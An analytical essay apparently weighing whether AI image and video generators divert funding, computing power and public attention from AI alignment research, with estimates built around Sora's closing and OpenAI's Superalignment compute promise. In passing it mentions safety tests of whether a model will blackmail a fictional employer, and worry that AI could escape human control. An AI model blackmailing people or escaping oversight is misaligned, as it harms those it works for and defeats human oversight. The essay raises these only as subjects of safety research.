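If 1 per cent of $3 billion would otherwise have gone to alignment, the loss is $30 million a year. That is about 5 per cent of the safety total for 2025 and under 2 per cent of the total expected for 2026. Coefficient would commit that much in less than three days at its August rate.

But 1 per cent is probably far too high. General Atlantic, which led both of Runway's recent rounds, invests other people's money and has to earn a return on it. If video had looked less promising, the firm would have considered other growing companies, many of them in AI. It wouldn't have considered an alignment charity, because a charity has no shares to sell and no profits to distribute.

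Only people investing their own money can choose to donate it instead of funding a video company. Suppose they supply 5 per cent of the $3 billion, or $150 million. Suppose also that they would have given a tenth of that to charity if video had been less attractive, and that 1 per cent of those gifts would have gone to AI safety. AI safety would then lose $150,000, so d would be 0.005 per cent.

Those inputs are guesses, but the last of them is generous. In *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026), Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, says that $40 billion a year would be less than a tenth of American philanthropy, which implies that American giving exceeds $400 billion a year. Together, the funders in the table expect to give less than 0.5% of that in 2026.

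A safety organisation can also be a business. Halcyon Futures, which starts and funds safety organisations, makes venture investments of up to $5 million and sometimes much more, and Coefficient also buys shares in for-profit AI companies. A start-up that sells tests for dangerous AI behaviour could lose an investor to a video start-up. But single AI companies are raising tens of billions of dollars, so investors interested in AI don't seem short of money for a promising small company.

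The value of another $30 million also depends on how alignment would use it. Coefficient says that a shortage of staff time is the main thing keeping it from having more impact. A recruitment post for its AI teams, *ai safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, claims that a new grantmaker would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year, and that with one fewer hire this money would usually go unspent. Coefficient has reason to stress the job's importance in an advertisement. Still, if the claim is roughly right, one unfilled post deprives alignment of as much money as video generation would if 1 per cent of a year's investment in it would otherwise have gone to alignment.

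Smaller applicants do run short of money. The Alignment Project received more than 800 applications and funded 60. In July 2026 a new initiative, grantmaking.ai, gave $1 million to 33 projects. Its reviewers had endorsed 91, so at least 58 endorsed projects got nothing from that round. Thirty million dollars would have paid for those projects many times over, if somebody had time to assess and supervise the work.

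### Where the two fields do compete

Media generators can make alignment research more expensive without taking a dollar from its donors. Both fields hire machine-learning engineers and rent chips, and Coefficient now encourages its grantees to ask for more money for computing and for salaries that can attract top talent. Let S be what safety organisations spend, c the share that goes on staff and computing, and p the proportion by which media generators raise those prices. The loss in purchasing power is then roughly

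S × c × p

If S is $1.85 billion, c is 80 per cent and p is 1 per cent, AI safety loses about $15 million. That is half the loss from a diversion of 1 per cent, even though no investor has made a different decision.

Nobody has measured p. For chips it may well be below 1 per cent, because frontier models dominate demand. Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* (2026), an article in a Kenyan news outlet, puts Anthropic's named computing contracts alone at roughly $637 billion over several years. For some kinds of engineer, p could be higher, because charities can't offer researchers anything like the shares that companies can. Kling's restructuring sets aside 15 per cent of the company for staff share schemes. At July's valuation that stake is worth $2.7 billion, more than all the funders in the table expect to give this year.

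The two fields can also compete for public research money. A science agency with a fixed budget for computer science may have to choose between a proposal on video generation and one on alignment, and d could be well above 1 per cent in such cases. Governments often avoid that choice by setting money aside for safety, so that safety proposals compete mainly with one another. AI Forge, a programme of the American agencies DARPA and the National Science Foundation, offers about $1.5 million each to university projects on subjects such as interpretability and control. State-backed investors also bought into Kling, but a fund created to build up an AI industry would presumably have backed another AI company instead.

 

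Kuaishou's adjusted profit fell by 30 per cent in the second quarter of 2026, as spending on AI reduced its margins. Without that spending, it would probably have made more profit or built better advertising software. At Google or OpenAI, an executive can move money from a video team to a safety team in the next budget, so the diversion ratio is probably higher there than anywhere else. Money not spent on video could also go to frontier models. Alibaba, Baidu and a Tencent subsidiary together bought a stake of about 1.5 per cent in Kling, worth some $275 million, and their groups all develop large language models.

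Nvidia has supported both fields. It invested in both of Runway's recent funding rounds, and in October 2026 it promised British research on the safety and security of AI agents $250 million worth of computing over five years. As a chipmaker, it gains when either field buys more chips, so its support for one need not reduce its support for the other.

### Safety grants that depend on AI shares

Money also flows from commercial AI into safety. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, led Anthropic's $124 million funding round in May 2021, according to Financial Express's *From AI safety startup to Wall Street* (2026). He is also the founding donor of the Survival and Flourishing Fund and is providing $34.1 million of its main 2026 round. The OpenAI Foundation owns about a quarter of OpenAI, so how much it can grant depends on the company's value.

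Much more charitable funding may follow. Smith cites an estimate by Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe that the planned share sales of Anthropic and OpenAI could create $370 billion in new charitable assets. Berger estimates that donors who spent a tenth of this each year would give away about $40 billion annually. If 1 per cent of that went to AI safety, the field would receive $400 million a year, over thirteen times the loss in the earlier 1 per cent example. Kahawatungu reports that Anthropic also plans to put 5 per cent of its shares into a Public Benefit Fund. That stake would be worth about $48 billion at the company's May valuation of $965 billion.

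This money counts towards G, alignment's gains from media generators, only to the extent that image and video products made the shares more valuable. Those products can't have added much directly to the value of Anthropic's shares. The company took in $16.28 billion in the first half of 2026, and Financial Express describes its business as built on writing, answering questions and, above all, coding. Excitement about AI pictures may have made investors keener on AI in general, but Tallinn invested a year before the image generators reached the public.

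OpenAI sells media generation, which could increase funding for AI safety through the OpenAI Foundation's quarter share of the company. If pictures and video made OpenAI worth $10 billion more, the Foundation's share would grow by $2.5 billion. If the Foundation gave away 5 per cent of that each year, and a quarter of its giving went to AI safety, as its plans for 2026 roughly imply, safety would gain about $31 million a year. That would offset the whole loss at a diversion ratio of 1 per cent.

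$10 billion is only 1 per cent of the value of a company worth around $1 trillion. Sora can't account for it, since CIW reports, second-hand, that the app earned about $2 million in total. Pictures made inside ChatGPT might account for it, if they attract subscribers who wouldn't otherwise have signed up. But subscribers pay one fee for pictures and text together, so the pictures' contribution is hard to isolate. At a more realistic d of 0.005 per cent, the break-even point falls to about $50 million of added value, which image generation could plausibly have supplied.

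Kling's success is less likely to help fund safety research, because the gains go to Kuaishou, its staff and investors such as Tencent, and none of them are among the safety funders in the table.

### Can donors with AI shares be independent?

Critics object that people who own part of an AI company have a financial reason not to fund anything that would hold the company back. These owners may prefer to fund technical research the company can use, rather than campaigns for strict regulation or a halt. If so, a dollar from AI shares buys less safety than a dollar from elsewhere, and G is smaller than the dollar totals suggest. The pressure may grow once Anthropic has public shareholders. ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) predicts that the demand for profits will test the company's founding commitment, and Mowshowitz thinks that in its filing Anthropic already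 plays down both the danger of AI and its own willingness to pay for safety.

Tallinn's stated priorities for his grants suggest that he isn't mainly trying to protect his shares. They include speed limits on AI, liability laws, off-switches and committees that could veto projects, and several of these could cost an AI company a lot of money.

Some funders have also tried to remove the conflict. Astralis refuses money from major AI companies and their employees. Coefficient announced in October 2026 that, by default, it would donate its shares in for-profit AI and biosecurity companies to the Against Malaria Foundation to keep its AI policy grants independent. If those companies do well, the gains on the donated shares would pay for mosquito nets rather than alignment research.

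Coefficient's policy covers only the shares it acquires through its own investments, not the wealth of the donors it advises. Smith calls Coefficient a favourite of Anthropic executives. Berger replies that it is "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation" and has less personally at stake than the rival companies. That may be true of its staff, but a donor can decline to finance a recommendation he dislikes. Tallinn's example shows that a shareholder can pay for restrictions on his own investment. It is weaker evidence of how thousands of employees would act when they may soon have shares to give away and their colleagues' jobs depend on the company's growth.

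## Computing power: the closing of Sora and where its resources went

Video generation and safety research compete most directly for computing power, because a company that does both can move chips from one to the other within weeks. Investment is harder to redirect, since a venture fund can't turn its stake in a video company into an alignment grant. In March 2026 OpenAI announced that it would close Sora, its video app, which gave outsiders a rare chance to see where chips and researchers go when a company shuts down a media generator.

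### Training chips and serving chips

To train a large model, a company links thousands of chips to work on the same calculation for weeks or months. The chips constantly exchange results, so they need very fast connections and are usually at one site. To serve a finished model, the company loads copies of it onto many smaller groups of chips, and each group answers its own users' requests. The groups rarely need to exchange data, so they can be in different cities.

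Most data-centre graphics chips can both train models and serve users. A company can easily serve users from a training cluster, though this wastes the expensive connections between its chips. Training on a serving fleet is harder, since chips scattered across several sites exchange data too slowly for most large training runs. Some companies also buy chips designed mainly for serving. A serving fleet must be large enough for the busiest hour of the day, so part of it may be idle at night, when researchers can use it for work that tolerates interruptions.

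Chips that serve models to users are useful for research even when they can't be used in a large training run. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a program scores the attempts, and developers adjust the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Generating those attempts is much the same computing work as answering users, and so is much alignment research. A team testing whether a model will blackmail a fictional employer runs a finished model through many scenarios, and an interpretability team runs one while recording its internal activity. Neither needs ten thousand linked chips, so as far as hardware was concerned, OpenAI could have given much of Sora's capacity to alignment researchers.

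OpenAI's budget determines where its computing power goes. Kahn (2024) reports in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* that the company reassesses each team's computing allowance every quarter, and that researchers can ask for extra "flex" capacity in between. The total is roughly fixed over a few months, so extra chips for one team have to come from another team or from spare capacity.

### Six months of Sora

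OpenAI showed its first Sora model in early 2024 and released the app in September 2025. Users could put themselves into short AI-generated videos, and OpenAI hoped to build a social network around sharing them. The app topped Apple's chart and reached a million downloads faster than ChatGPT had, according to Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app*. AP's *OpenAI pulls the plug on Sora* (2026) describes the app as an attempt to win attention, and potentially advertising money, from TikTok, YouTube and Instagram.

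Interest in Sora soon faded. New downloads fell by 32 per cent from November to December, when most apps do well, according to Appfigures data cited in Engadget's *OpenAI is shutting down its Sora video generation app* (2026). By January they had fallen 45 per cent, Axios says, citing TechCrunch. Sora peaked at 1 million daily users, then dropped below 500,000, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Kotaku summarises. Meanwhile, Disney had agreed to license more than 200 of its characters for Sora videos and to invest $1 billion in OpenAI.

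OpenAI was also turning towards business customers. Its rival Anthropic was doing well with coding tools, and according to Engadget, OpenAI's own push to attract coders and data analysts began with GPT-5.2, its "code red" response to a strong new model from Google. In March 2026 Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications, told staff that "we cannot miss this moment because we are distracted by side quests", according to Gizmodo, citing the Journal. Peers's *OpenAI, Musk and Focus* reports the same instruction to concentrate on business customers.

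OpenAI announced on 24 March that it would close Sora. The Disney deal ended too, and a source told Axios that no money had been paid under it. OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation* gives 26 April as the closing date for the app and website, and 24 September for the API, which let other companies' software use Sora. OpenAI could therefore free some of Sora's chips in the spring but had to keep others running for API customers.

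### What Sora cost

Published estimates of Sora's daily cost differ by a factor of fifteen. The Journal reported that Sora "was losing roughly a million dollars a day", a claim that, as Kotaku quotes it, comes from one unnamed person familiar with the matter. Forbes estimated $15 million a day when the app was still new. Futurism's *Sora-ing Costs* reports that an analyst at the financial firm Cantor Fitzgerald told Forbes a ten-second clip might cost OpenAI about $1.30. It also warns that the total depends on chip prices, efficiency and the number of videos people make, all of which keep changing.

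The Journal's figure is Sora's loss after revenue, while Forbes estimated its spending. This difference explains almost none of the gap between the two figures, because the app reportedly earned only about $2 million in total. The number of videos may explain more. The table converts each estimate into a number of clips, at $1.30 each, and a number of chips, at an assumed rent of $2.50 an hour.

| | $1 million a day | $15 million a day |
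|---|---|---|
| Cost per year | $365 million | $5.5 billion |
| Clips per day | about 770,000 | about 11.5 million |
| Chips in use | about 17,000 | 250,000 |
| Chips for alignment if d is 1% | about 170 | 2,500 |

At the higher estimate, each of the million daily users at Sora's peak would have made more than eleven clips a day, and OpenAI would have needed one chip for every four users. At the lower estimate, the half-million remaining users would have made one or two clips each per day, which is more plausible. OpenAI may also have found ways to make each clip more cheaply. Bill Peebles, who led Sora, called its economics "completely unsustainable" in October 2025, but that could be true at either estimate.

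Even a small share of Sora's chips could be a lot for a small alignment team. OpenAI's former Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems smarter than people, had about 25 members near its end. One per cent of the chips would give each member of a team that size about seven more on the lower estimate and 100 more on the higher one. Seven extra chips would help someone run more tests on a small model, while 100 would allow quite different experiments.

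Neither estimate measures the opportunity cost. According to Axios, all the frontier companies are short of processing power for both research and products. A chip that costs $60 a day to rent may earn much more running a coding agent for a bank. OpenAI might therefore have closed Sora even if the app had covered its costs.

Over several years, a successful app can also pay for chips that the company would not otherwise have bought. Disney's $1 billion would have covered about two years and nine months of losses at the lower figure, but only 67 days of spending at the higher one. If Sora had kept its users, it might eventually have added to OpenAI's supply of computing power, and some of the extra chips could have gone to safety. Instead, it used chips from a limited supply and brought in almost no money.

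### Where the chips and staff went

OpenAI closed Sora to free resources for more profitable investments, according to the Journal report that *OpenAI Exits Video Generation* cites. The Decoder, also drawing on the Journal, reports that the company cancelled training runs for new video models altogether and moved computing power to coding, business products and AI agents. Heath (2026), who was visiting OpenAI's coding team when the news broke, also writes that the company was winding down "side bets" like Sora to move resources to coding agents.

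In Boing Boing's *OpenAI pulls plug on Sora after realizing it built a money incinerator*, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, says that the company needs to concentrate its computing power on the "next generation of automated researchers and companies". An automated researcher is an AI system that does scientific work with little human help, which could include research on AI itself.

OpenAI closed Sora but kept its researchers. A spokesperson told Engadget that the Sora team would continue with "world simulation research to advance robotics", which means building world models, a problem closer to general AI than making a video product.

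None of the accounts by Axios, Engadget, AP and Semafor's *OpenAI shuts down Sora gaming app* (2026) mentions any gain for alignment teams. The only change to safety work they report is in its management. At the staff meeting about Sora, OpenAI also announced that oversight of safety would pass from Altman to Mark Chen, the chief research officer, and that Greg Brockman, the president, would oversee security. Altman would use the freed time to raise capital and secure data centres, according to Axios, which credits The Information. The change could help safety researchers if Chen has more time for their requests than Altman did, but it could also hurt them because he is responsible for the rest of the research too and has to weigh their requests against those of teams building the next model.

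This silence is good evidence that OpenAI did not move a large amount of computing power from Sora to safety research. Critics had accused the company for years of neglecting safety, so it would surely have advertised a decision to give alignment a fifth of Sora's chips. A small transfer could easily have gone unmentioned, because companies seldom publish how they divide their chips between teams, and a spokesperson explaining the end of a popular app has little reason to mention that an interpretability group got another 200 chips.

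Some of Sora's chips may still help alignment if the automated researchers Altman has in mind spend part of their time on it. OpenAI's plan for alignment in 2023 was to build a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher" and then run it on vast amounts of computing power. But a system that can do alignment research can probably do capabilities research as well, and a company under commercial pressure has obvious reasons to use it for that.

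### The promise of 20 per cent

In July 2023 OpenAI made a public commitment that should have protected alignment research from this kind of competition. It set up the Superalignment team under Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, and set a four-year deadline for solving the alignment problem. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI promised the team 20 per cent of "the compute we've secured to date", to be used over those four years.

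A source told Kahn that the team never learned whether the promise meant 20 per cent each year, 5 per cent each year, or very little until a large allocation in the fourth year. The promise also covered only the computing power that OpenAI had secured by July 2023. Suppose the company had 100 units then and doubled its total every year. Twenty units a year would be 20 per cent of the total in the first year but only 2.5 per cent in the fourth, and 5.3 per cent over the four years. Five units a year would be 1.3 per cent over the same period.

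Even if OpenAI had kept the promise, closing Sora would not have given alignment more computing power. The promised amount was fixed by what the company had in 2023, so neither Sora's growth nor its closing would have changed it, and d is zero in both cases. If OpenAI had promised 20 per cent of all its computing power at any given time, d would have been 20 per cent for any chips that weren't already counted as alignment's.

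Six people familiar with Superalignment told Kahn that the team never received anything close to the promised 20 per cent and had to work with a much smaller quarterly budget. Managers also routinely turned down its requests for flex capacity. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, passed on the refusals, and Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, took part in the decisions. In December 2023 the team published experiments in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one, but one source said the shortage held back its more ambitious ideas.

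The sources were anonymous, and some may have been angry with the company, but Leike's public statement on resigning in May 2024 supports part of their account. He wrote that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute" and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions, and it disbanded the team after Sutskever and Leike left. The 2023 announcement expected "many teams to contribute" to the effort, so chips used for alignment elsewhere in OpenAI might count towards the 20 per cent, but the company would have to publish figures to show this.

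The refused flex requests are better evidence about d than the broken promise is, because they were requests for spare chips, and d depends on what happens to chips that become spare. Superalignment repeatedly asked for such chips and usually failed to get them, which suggests that d was close to zero at OpenAI in 2023 and 2024, at least for that team. The team's influence inside the company also mattered. Some of Kahn's sources said the shortage worsened after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to dismiss Altman and lost his standing after Altman's return. Another said the shortage had existed from the start.

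All this happened more than a year before the Sora app launched. OpenAI may have used some chips to train the first Sora model, which it unveiled while the Superalignment team was still asking for more chips, and ChatGPT could already generate images. But nobody was serving videos to a million people. Since alignment research was short of chips before the app existed, there was little reason to expect that closing the app would end the shortage.

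### How much one closing can prove

In a natural experiment, an outside event changes one thing and leaves the rest mostly unchanged, so researchers can compare what happened before and after. A good natural experiment for estimating d would be a court order that made a single AI company stop generating video for reasons unrelated to its chips. If the company published its computing budgets, anyone could see how much of the freed capacity went to alignment.

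OpenAI closed Sora partly to free chips for coding and business products, so most of those chips were committed from the start. By contrast, a company that closed a video app because of lawsuits, at a time when it had chips to spare, might have let its safety researchers use them for a while.

Concerns about lawsuits and reputation may have contributed at OpenAI too. Axios' *OpenAI pivots from consumer hype to business reality* notes that the closing removed a category of copyright and safety problems before a possible IPO. AP notes that OpenAI had to restrict videos of public figures such as Martin Luther King Jr. after protests from family estates and an actors' union. Boing Boing dismisses copyright as the cause and blames the computing power Sora used and its loss of users. The more the legal reasons counted, the more we can learn from the case about where chips go when a company drops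 video for reasons other than freeing them, but most accounts give the shortage of chips the larger role.

The closing is also weak evidence of what would happen if media generation as a whole progressed more slowly. Sacra's *Why Sora failed* (2026) says that ByteDance's Seedance, Google's Veo and Kuaishou's Kling had overtaken Sora before OpenAI closed it. Each of these companies owns a large video platform, which supplies new footage for training and, presumably, an audience for the generated videos. Kling's owner agreed its RMB19 billion investment round less than four months after OpenAI's announcement, so investors evidently didn't conclude from Sora's failure that video generation in general would fail. Some of Sora's users may have moved to these rivals, which would then need more chips.

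OpenAI has left video products. It told Axios that it would not add video generation to ChatGPT, but the chatbot's image generator will stay, according to TechFinitive's *So long, Sora*. The company therefore still uses some of its chips for media generation.

Given those limits, the case is consistent with a diversion ratio of zero, or of 1 or 2 per cent, but is hard to reconcile with 20 per cent. The ratio could be much higher at a laboratory with a stronger commitment to safety, or with rules that gave alignment a set share of all its chips. It might be lower at a company that only makes videos, since it would have no alignment team to receive the chips.

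The closing is better evidence that freed resources can go to products built on frontier models. OpenAI redirected computing power from video to coding, business products and AI agents. It also cancelled video training runs, which could have freed linked chips for training its main models. Moving chips from video training to frontier training is more dangerous than using them to run products, because it contributes directly to the systems that alignment researchers worry about most. Running a coding agent for an insurance company contributes only indirectly, by earning money for later training and perhaps helping some customer build AI faster.

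The break-even rule for researchers gives a rough estimate for chips too, if they trade off in the same way, which nobody has shown. Suppose 1 per cent of Sora's capacity went to alignment, 20 per cent to developing frontier models, and the rest to paying customers. The closing then made the world less safe if one unit of alignment work offsets fewer than 20 units of capabilities work. That is the case at Kidd's ratios but not at the later suggestion of 100. If alignment got nothing while frontier models gained, the closing made the world less safe at any ratio, and people who worry about extinction had some reason to prefer that OpenAI keep making videos.

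## Public and political attention: do deepfakes crowd out concern about extinction?

Voters and politicians have limited time for AI. Much of what they hear about image and video generators concerns deepfakes, such as forged campaign adverts or fake nude pictures of real women. If these stories draw attention away from the risk of extinction, alignment research loses public support and perhaps some useful laws. But alignment research may gain if the stories make people take AI more seriously in general.

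### Two models of attention

In the model psychologists call the "finite pool of worry", people have limited mental and emotional resources, so anxiety about one urgent threat leaves less for others. In a competing model, affect generalisation, worry about one threat spreads to others. *Cross-crisis effects of COVID-19 on air pollution risk perception and mental stress* contrasts the two models and describes the existing evidence as mixed.

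Both can be partly right. Let A be the attention people pay to AI risks of every kind, and s the share of it that goes to extinction. Then

attention to extinction = s × A

A deepfake scandal probably lowers s, extinction's share of concern about AI, because people who talk about AI that week talk about fake pictures. It probably also raises A, total concern about AI, because some of those people weren't thinking about AI before. Suppose a voter divides 100 points of concern among all public issues and gives AI 10, of which 20 per cent, or 2 points, is about extinction. If a scandal raises AI to 15 points and cuts extinction's share to 15 per cent, extinction has 2.25 points, a slight gain. If its share falls to 10 per cent, it has 1.5 points. When A grows by half, concern about extinction falls only if its share falls by more than a third.

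Research on climate change shows how hard it is to choose between the models. Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19 on UK climate change*, surveyed the same 1,858 British residents in April 2019 and June 2020. They found little evidence that the pandemic had reduced concern about the climate, which people still rated a bigger threat than COVID-19. Yet *Climate Anxiety in Perspective*, a review of research on young people, cites studies in which worry about the climate, online discussion of it and attention to news about it all fell during the pandemic. The findings may differ partly because the studies measured different things, since someone can stay just as worried about the climate while reading fewer articles about it.

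Concern should spill over more easily between deepfakes and extinction than between a virus and the climate, since deepfakes and extinction risk both come from AI. Learning that a computer can forge anyone's face should, if anything, make people more worried that AI will escape human control, because it is a vivid sign that the technology is powerful and that companies release it before they can prevent abuse. But someone who comes to think of AI risk as fake pictures may decide that a ban on fake pictures has dealt with it. Critics also often attack the weakest item on a list of dangers and ignore the rest, so a failed prediction about deepfakes could damage the credibility of people who also warn about extinction.

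### What extinction headlines do to other worries

The public argument has mostly been about whether concern about extinction crowds out attention to other harms from AI, rather than the reverse. After a wave of warnings about extinction in the spring of 2023, critics complained that such talk drew attention away from biased algorithms, surveillance and other harms that AI was already causing. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) describes this "Distraction Argument" as one of the three most popular, and reports that academics had given all three little or no attention.

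*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested the claim in three online survey experiments with 10,800 participants, none of whom took part in more than one. The first ran in February 2024 with 3,000 Americans, the second in May with 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third in June with 4,800 Americans. A control group saw no headlines. Participants in the other groups each saw five headlines with their opening lines. One group's headlines were about existential risks, another's about immediate harms and another's about AI's benefits. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the headlines would differ between groups in topic but not in style.

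Participants then rated AI's capability to cause various outcomes, the likelihood of those outcomes within ten years, and the impact if they happened. The table shows how much the extinction headlines changed the average rating compared with the control group. The number in brackets is the p-value, adjusted for the many hypotheses tested. A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least that large if the headlines had no effect.

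| Rating | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability to cause existential harm, 1–5 | +0.28 (under 0.01) | | +0.25 (0.01) |
| Capability to cause existential harm, 1–10 | | | +0.31 (0.25) |
| Capability to cause immediate harm, 1–5 | +0.18 (under 0.01) | | +0.12 (0.22) |
| Capability to cause immediate harm, 1–10 | | | +0.14 (0.56) |
| Likelihood of immediate harm, 1–10 | | +0.36 (0.37) | +0.07 (0.71) |
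| Impact of immediate harm, 1–10 | | −0.42 (0.051) | +0.11 (0.67) |

The extinction headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause an existential disaster by about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale, but did not consistently make immediate harms seem less serious. The only worrying result is a fall of 0.42 in Study 2, which narrowly missed statistical significance at the usual 0.05 threshold. Study 3 deserves more weight because it was larger and each participant rated every statement instead of one chosen at random. The 95 per cent confidence intervals implied by its unadjusted p-values exclude a fall of more than about 0.2 points on all three ten-point ratings of immediate harm. Any distracting effect of extinction headlines is therefore very small, at least straight after reading.

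Participants also rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones, and AI as more capable of causing them. They rated the impact of the two about equally, which is odd if they took "existential" literally, since human extinction should be worse than biased hiring software. Perhaps they rated anything that sounded bad highly, or never really pictured extinction.

Some critics had given up the distraction argument before this study appeared. One of them, Arvind Narayanan, who co-wrote *AI Snake Oil* and is a prominent sceptic about extinction risk, has said publicly that he was wrong about it. He thinks events have not confirmed distraction either in individual opinion or among the groups that lobby governments. He also thinks that people worried about safety and people worried about ethics have often benefited from each other's efforts, despite being unwilling to work together.

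### Why the reverse is still open

Concern about the immediate harms of AI could crowd out concern about extinction, even if warnings about extinction don't reduce concern about immediate harms. Participants in Hoes and Gilardi's surveys were already highly concerned about immediate harms, and such concern is presumably hard to dislodge. Extinction seemed to them less likely and further from daily life, so concern about it might give way more easily.

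One group in Hoes and Gilardi's study read headlines about immediate harms. They plot that group's ratings of existential risk but give no estimate of the effect in the text. Anyone could calculate one from the data they have deposited, but it would answer a slightly different question, because the headlines covered immediate harms in general, not just deepfakes.

Rating scales are also a poor way to test whether attention is fixed, because participants can rate every danger ten out of ten without having to choose which one to spend an evening writing to a senator about. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) accepts that the experiments are evidence against simple distraction in individuals, but says they leave open what happens to political agendas, funding and regulators' attention.

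A better experiment would randomly assign people to four groups. One would read stories about deepfakes, and another would read equally upsetting stories unrelated to AI, to separate the effect of deepfakes from that of bad news. A third would read the deepfake stories plus a paragraph saying that many AI scientists also worry about extinction. The fourth, a control group, would read nothing. Everyone would then rate the danger of extinction, divide 100 points among public issues and split a real donation between charities. The researchers would repeat these measures a month later, because an effect that lasted only a few hours would hardly matter to politics.

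The number of participants needed in each group is roughly

16 × (standard deviation)² ÷ (smallest effect worth finding)²

for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the effect at the usual threshold. With an assumed standard deviation of 2.5 points on a ten-point scale and an effect of 0.2, that comes to 2,500 per group, or 10,000 in all. Hoes and Gilardi recruited slightly more than that, so the experiment is feasible.

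If concern is a finite pool, the deepfake group would give extinction fewer points, whereas if the two concerns are complements, it would give more points to both extinction and AI as a whole. The fourth group would be the most useful to campaigners, because it would show whether connecting a deepfake scandal to extinction is enough to make people more concerned about extinction.

### Searches, news and campaign messages

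The evidence outside surveys is broader but messier. In late 2023, someone working in AI governance checked whether that spring's surge of interest in extinction had hurt campaigns about present harms. Searches for most of the campaigners and organisations studied held steady or rose. In a simple statistical model, a rise of one standard deviation in searches about existential risk was associated with a rise of 0.3 in searches for the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, and a fall of 0.3 in searches for copyright. Most of the other effects were indistinguishable from zero.

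Copyright is the topic on that list most closely related to image generators, so the fall in searches for it is interesting. But people look up copyright for many reasons, and the model's result depends on the assumption that no unmeasured factor drove both kinds of search. Funding also continued. The Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years in 2021 and another $1.33 million over three years in August 2023. The clearest sign of crowding out came from the British government's AI Safety Summit that November, where three of the four round tables on risk dealt with subjects related to existential risk. A summit has a fixed number of sessions, so adding one on a subject means dropping one on another.

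Extinction is a minor topic in the news. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) analysed English-language articles from 27 countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. The study used GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, to find 16,312 articles that reported harms or risks and to sort those harms into categories. An article could count in several categories.

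| Category | Share of articles |
|---|---|
| Societal, including jobs and political manipulation | 50.6% |
| Legal and rights-related, including privacy and bias | 32.9% |
| Cognitive, including over-reliance on AI | 14.2% |
| Content safety, including sexual deepfakes | 8.3% |
| Existential | 7.2% |
| Environmental | 1.9% |

Deepfakes are spread across several categories. A forged speech counts as societal, a cloned voice as a privacy violation and a fake nude as content safety, which also includes chatbots that explain how to build weapons. Deepfakes therefore probably get more coverage than extinction, but the categories don't show how much more. The researchers also checked 1,060 of the model's labels by hand and found that about 15 per cent were plainly wrong.

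These shares can't show displacement, since extinction might have had 7 per cent of the coverage, or less, in a world without deepfakes. The regional differences are weak evidence that coverage of one topic increases coverage of the other. Existential risk had its largest share of coverage in Europe and the Middle East, at 9 per cent, and both regions also had above-average shares for content safety, at 11.5 and 15.6 per cent. African outlets were below average on both. With only six regions, this pattern may just reflect which newspapers write more about all of AI's dangers. A stronger test would be to follow the same newspapers week by week and check whether articles about extinction become rarer after a big deepfake scandal.

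Campaigners care more about which stories make people act. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 messages about AI, three on each of six themes, with 1,063 Americans in October 2025. Respondents answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and least compelling of four messages. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, and those about existential risk did worst. Existential risk ranked last or second to last in most demographic groups, but fourth of the six themes among people aged 18 to 24.

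The researchers suggest that people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and struggle to engage with a danger unlike anything in their own lives. They want campaigners to talk about jobs and children instead, hoping that public pressure will produce laws that also reduce the larger risks. Two of the four authors work for the Seismic Foundation, which wants to mobilise the public on AI, so they have a practical interest in the answer.

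The test had no deepfake theme, and its method can't show whether one worry displaces another. Respondents pick the most compelling of four messages, so choosing one about jobs means the other three lose, even if the respondent is no less worried about their subjects. The test does show that extinction messages do poorly when people have to choose, which gives campaigners some reason to fear being crowded out.

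The search data that Trippenbach and colleagues collected are more relevant. In August 2025, American newspapers reported on teenagers who had killed themselves after long conversations with chatbots. At about the same time, searches for "AI regulation", which had been close to zero for years, rose noticeably, while searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low. A story about a present harm apparently made people want rules for AI without making them think about extinction. In the notation above, A rose and s probably fell. Deepfake stories might well have the same effect.

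### State legislatures

Legislators have a limited number of days in session, whereas newspapers can add pages and people can worry about two things at once. *How Deepfake Regulation Dominated State AI Policy in 2025*, a review by the bill-tracking service MultiState, counts 1,208 AI bills in American states that year and 144 new laws, of which 67, or nearly half, were about deepfakes.

The share of bills was smaller. In an earlier count that year, *Deepfake Legislation in 2025 Dominates State AI Bills Signed into Law* (2025) found that 301 of 1,080 AI bills, or 28 per cent, dealt with deepfakes. Governors had signed 68 of these, a success rate of 23 per cent, compared with less than 7 per cent for all other AI bills. CAID's *Deepfakes and the Law*, which uses a narrower definition, finds only 125 deepfake bills in 2025, with a much lower success rate.

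CAID also explains why these bills pass more easily than ambitious ones. A bill on fake sexual images identifies a victim, defines the act, sets a penalty and refers to an existing criminal law, usually on harassment or revenge pornography. Legislators of both parties can vote for it without deciding what they think about AI regulation in general. A bill on frontier models needs new definitions and a regulator able to judge safety plans, and its supporters have to fight some of the richest companies in the world.

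So legislators spend much less time on deepfakes than the number of laws suggests. The 301 bills average about six per state. If each took five hours of debate, a high estimate because most bills die early, the average legislature would have spent about 30 hours on them. How much time this took from frontier regulation depends on how legislators would otherwise have used those hours, as with researchers and chips. Most states had no frontier bill waiting for a hearing, so the time might have gone to roads or property tax.

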